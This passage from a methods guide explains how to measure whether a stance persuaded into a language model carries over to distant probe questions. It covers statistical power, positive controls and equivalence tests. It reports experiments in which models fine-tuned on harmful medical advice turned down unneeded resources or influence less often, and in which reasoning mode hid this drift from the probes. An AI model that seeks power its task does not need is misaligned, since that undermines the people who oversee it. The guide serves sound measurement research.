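Most of the gain comes from the first few dozen probes, which helps because far probes take a lot of work to write and check. An experimenter who used a single probe would not notice the problem, because the answers to that probe would give a standard error of 2 points but would not show how results differ on other probes.

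*evalci* (2026), a library for comparing model evaluations, accounts for grouping by resampling whole groups of related answers instead of single ones. But such corrections tend to make intervals too narrow when there are few groups, and *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 as the standard minimum. With 20 probes, a *t*-test on the 20 differences is a reasonable alternative. Arguments need the same care as probes, because repeating one argument a thousand times doesn't show whether the result holds for other arguments.

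### Choose probes with room to move

If 95% of control runs already oppose a helmet law, persuasion can raise opposition by at most 5 points. The experimenter should therefore look for probes that the model answers each way about half the time. Probes are easy to adjust after a pilot with control runs. For example, if the model nearly always supports requiring helmets for all riders, the experimenter could ask about riders over 21 instead. The main experiment then needs fresh control runs, because a probe may have landed near 50% in the pilot by chance.

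Answers near the top or bottom of the scale vary less, so a shift of a given size is easier to detect there. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how often models turned down chances to gain resources or influence that their task didn't need. The smallest change that 30 questions in six wordings each could detect was about 3 points for a model that turned down these chances about 95% of the time, and about 6.5 to 11 points for models that did so 85% or 63% of the time.

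However, the same argument will usually produce a smaller shift when opposition starts near 0% or 100%. Suppose it multiplies the odds of opposing the law by 1.63 wherever the model starts. Opposition that starts at 50% rises to 62%, which takes about 265 runs per group to detect. Opposition that starts at 95% rises only to 96.9%, which takes about 1,740 runs per group to detect, and a rise from 5% to 7.9% takes about 1,120. Starting near 50% is still best, unless the experimenter has reason to think persuasion moves all answers by the same number of percentage points.

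For a yes/no question, recording the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" removes the randomness of sampling one answer. In one of Miller's examples, this cuts the variance by two thirds. It only works if the model answers straight away, since a model that reasons first may reach different conclusions in different runs. The alternative is to ask each question several times, but the benefit is limited. In another example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited answers would only lower it to about 6.6.

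Miller advises against reducing randomness by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how varied its answers are. At a temperature of zero, a model that would otherwise say "yes" 70% of the time always says "yes". If persuasion lowers the 70% to 55%, the model still always says "yes", so its answers don't show the shift.

### Show that the probe can detect something

A *positive control* is a condition known to change the answers to a probe. For the helmet law, it could be an argument about helmets. If even that leaves the answers unchanged, the probe is useless, and unchanged answers after the privacy argument are not evidence that the stance failed to carry over.

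A strong positive control doesn't show that an experiment can detect small effects. If the helmet argument moves answers by 30 points, the experiment could still miss a shift of 6. The experimenter can add a group in which only a fifth of the runs include the helmet argument, which should give an average shift of 6 points. This tests whether the study has enough runs, but not whether the probe responds to a slight change in every run. Testing that requires weaker arguments as well.

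Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers in steps from none to all. Every version received the same amount of training, so only the harmful content differed. Kaplan also compared each model with itself, using two independent sets of answers. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

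Comparing doses showed that the probes can miss an effect. The table shows how much less often Qwen3.5-9B turned down unneeded resources or influence than a version trained only on correct advice did.

| Harmful share of training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

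When the model in Kaplan's experiment reasoned before answering, the change was almost undetectable until most of the training data was harmful. That experiment changed the model's weights, and a stance that exists only in the context may behave differently. But whether the model reasons could affect a probe's sensitivity more than hundreds of extra runs would, so it is worth testing the probe both with and without reasoning.

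A positive control that works on one model may not work on another. Liu and colleagues' examples of bad advice had a large effect on Gemini but none on several other models. In Kaplan's experiment, a hundred harmful exchanges in the prompt had little or no effect on Qwen with reasoning turned on. The positive control therefore has to use the same model, probe and settings as the persuasion.

### Use the prediction and the whole range of distances

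Experimenters can also reduce the number of runs by predicting the direction of the shift in advance and counting only a shift in that direction. They can then use a one-sided test, which needs about 21% fewer runs. To detect a 6-point shift, that means about 860 runs per group instead of 1,089. However, even a large shift in the opposite direction can't then count as a finding.

Testing a series of distances instead of setting one cut-off for "far" gives a larger gain in sensitivity. In this invented example, the experimenter has estimated the links beforehand, the direct shift is 40 points, and each result has a standard error of 3 points.

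| Link strength | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted carryover | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Measured carryover | 1 | 5 | 14 | 19 | 31 |

The probes with a link of 0.15 are inconclusive on their own, since their 95% interval runs from about −1 to 11. A straight line fitted to all five results has a slope of 40 points per unit of link strength, with an interval from 30 to 50. Carryover therefore rises with link strength about as fast as forecast.

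The probes with the strongest links contribute most to that slope and are usually also the most open to priming, so the experimenter should check whether the slope remains without them. Here, the first three results alone give a slope of 43, with an interval from about 16 to 71. This estimate is much less precise, but the trend doesn't depend on the nearest probes.

### The ratio of far to direct shift

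Researchers can also report the far shift as a percentage of the direct shift, as Coppock and Green do. This lets them compare studies in which persuasion worked to different degrees. If one argument moves the stance by 40 points and the helmet answer by 6, and another moves them by 20 and 3, both have a ratio of 15%.

The ratio of the probe shift to the direct shift is less precise when the direct shift is small. Suppose each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. A direct shift of 40 points and a probe shift of 6 give a ratio of 15%, with an interval from about 0% to 30%. Shifts of 8 and 1.2 give the same ratio, but the interval runs from about −60% to 90%. Both measurements should use the same scale. If they come from copies of the same conversations, the analysis should resample whole conversations, as Coppock and Green resampled whole respondents.

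Priming also distorts the ratio, probably by adding more to the direct shift than to the far one, because the question about the stance repeats the words of the argument. If priming accounts for 10 of the 40 points of direct shift and none of the 6 points of far shift, the real ratio is 6/30, or 20%, rather than 15%. So a low ratio may mean that the direct shift was partly due to priming, not that the stance failed to spread.

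### When does no difference mean no effect?

A result that isn't statistically significant could mean that the stance doesn't transfer or that the study was too small to detect the transfer. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, because a small enough test can't detect any difference between them.

*Equivalence testing* checks whether the data rule out a shift as large as a margin chosen in advance, which is the smallest shift that would matter. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one against a shift above the margin and one against a shift below its negative. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those two limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses the 5% level.

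Suppose the forecast for the helmet question is 6 points and the experimenter sets the margin at 4. Two studies each find a shift of 0.5 points, with independent yes/no answers and a yes rate near 50%.

| Runs per group | Measured shift | 90% interval | Rules out 4 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 | Yes |
| 200 | 0.5 | −7.7 to 8.7 | No |

The larger study shows that any transfer to this probe is smaller than 4 points, so the forecast was wrong. The smaller study's results are compatible with no transfer, but also with a transfer larger than the forecast. A study needs about 2,700 runs per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 4-point shift when the true shift is zero.

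Coppock and Green's results include a real case of each kind. If 15% is the smallest ratio that would matter, the pooled interval (−8% to 6%) rules it out, but the interval for the elite sample (−25.7% to 26.2%) doesn't. The elite sample alone would therefore be poor evidence that elites' attitudes fail to spread. These are 95% intervals. The 90% intervals would be a little narrower, but the one for the elite sample would probably still include 15%.

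The equivalence margin has to be based on the predicted effect. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points, which is sensible because the main differences it studies are 30 to 48 points. But if a far probe is predicted to move by only 3 points, a study could pass a 5-point test even when the full predicted effect is present. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. Those margins are 2.6 and 8.7 points for the two helmet studies, and readers can compare them with the shift they think would matter.

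Even a narrow interval applies only to the conditions tested. With reasoning on, Kaplan's model trained on 75% harmful advice differed from the comparison model by −1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 1.4. That result passes a 5-point equivalence test, yet with reasoning off the same model differed by 30 points.
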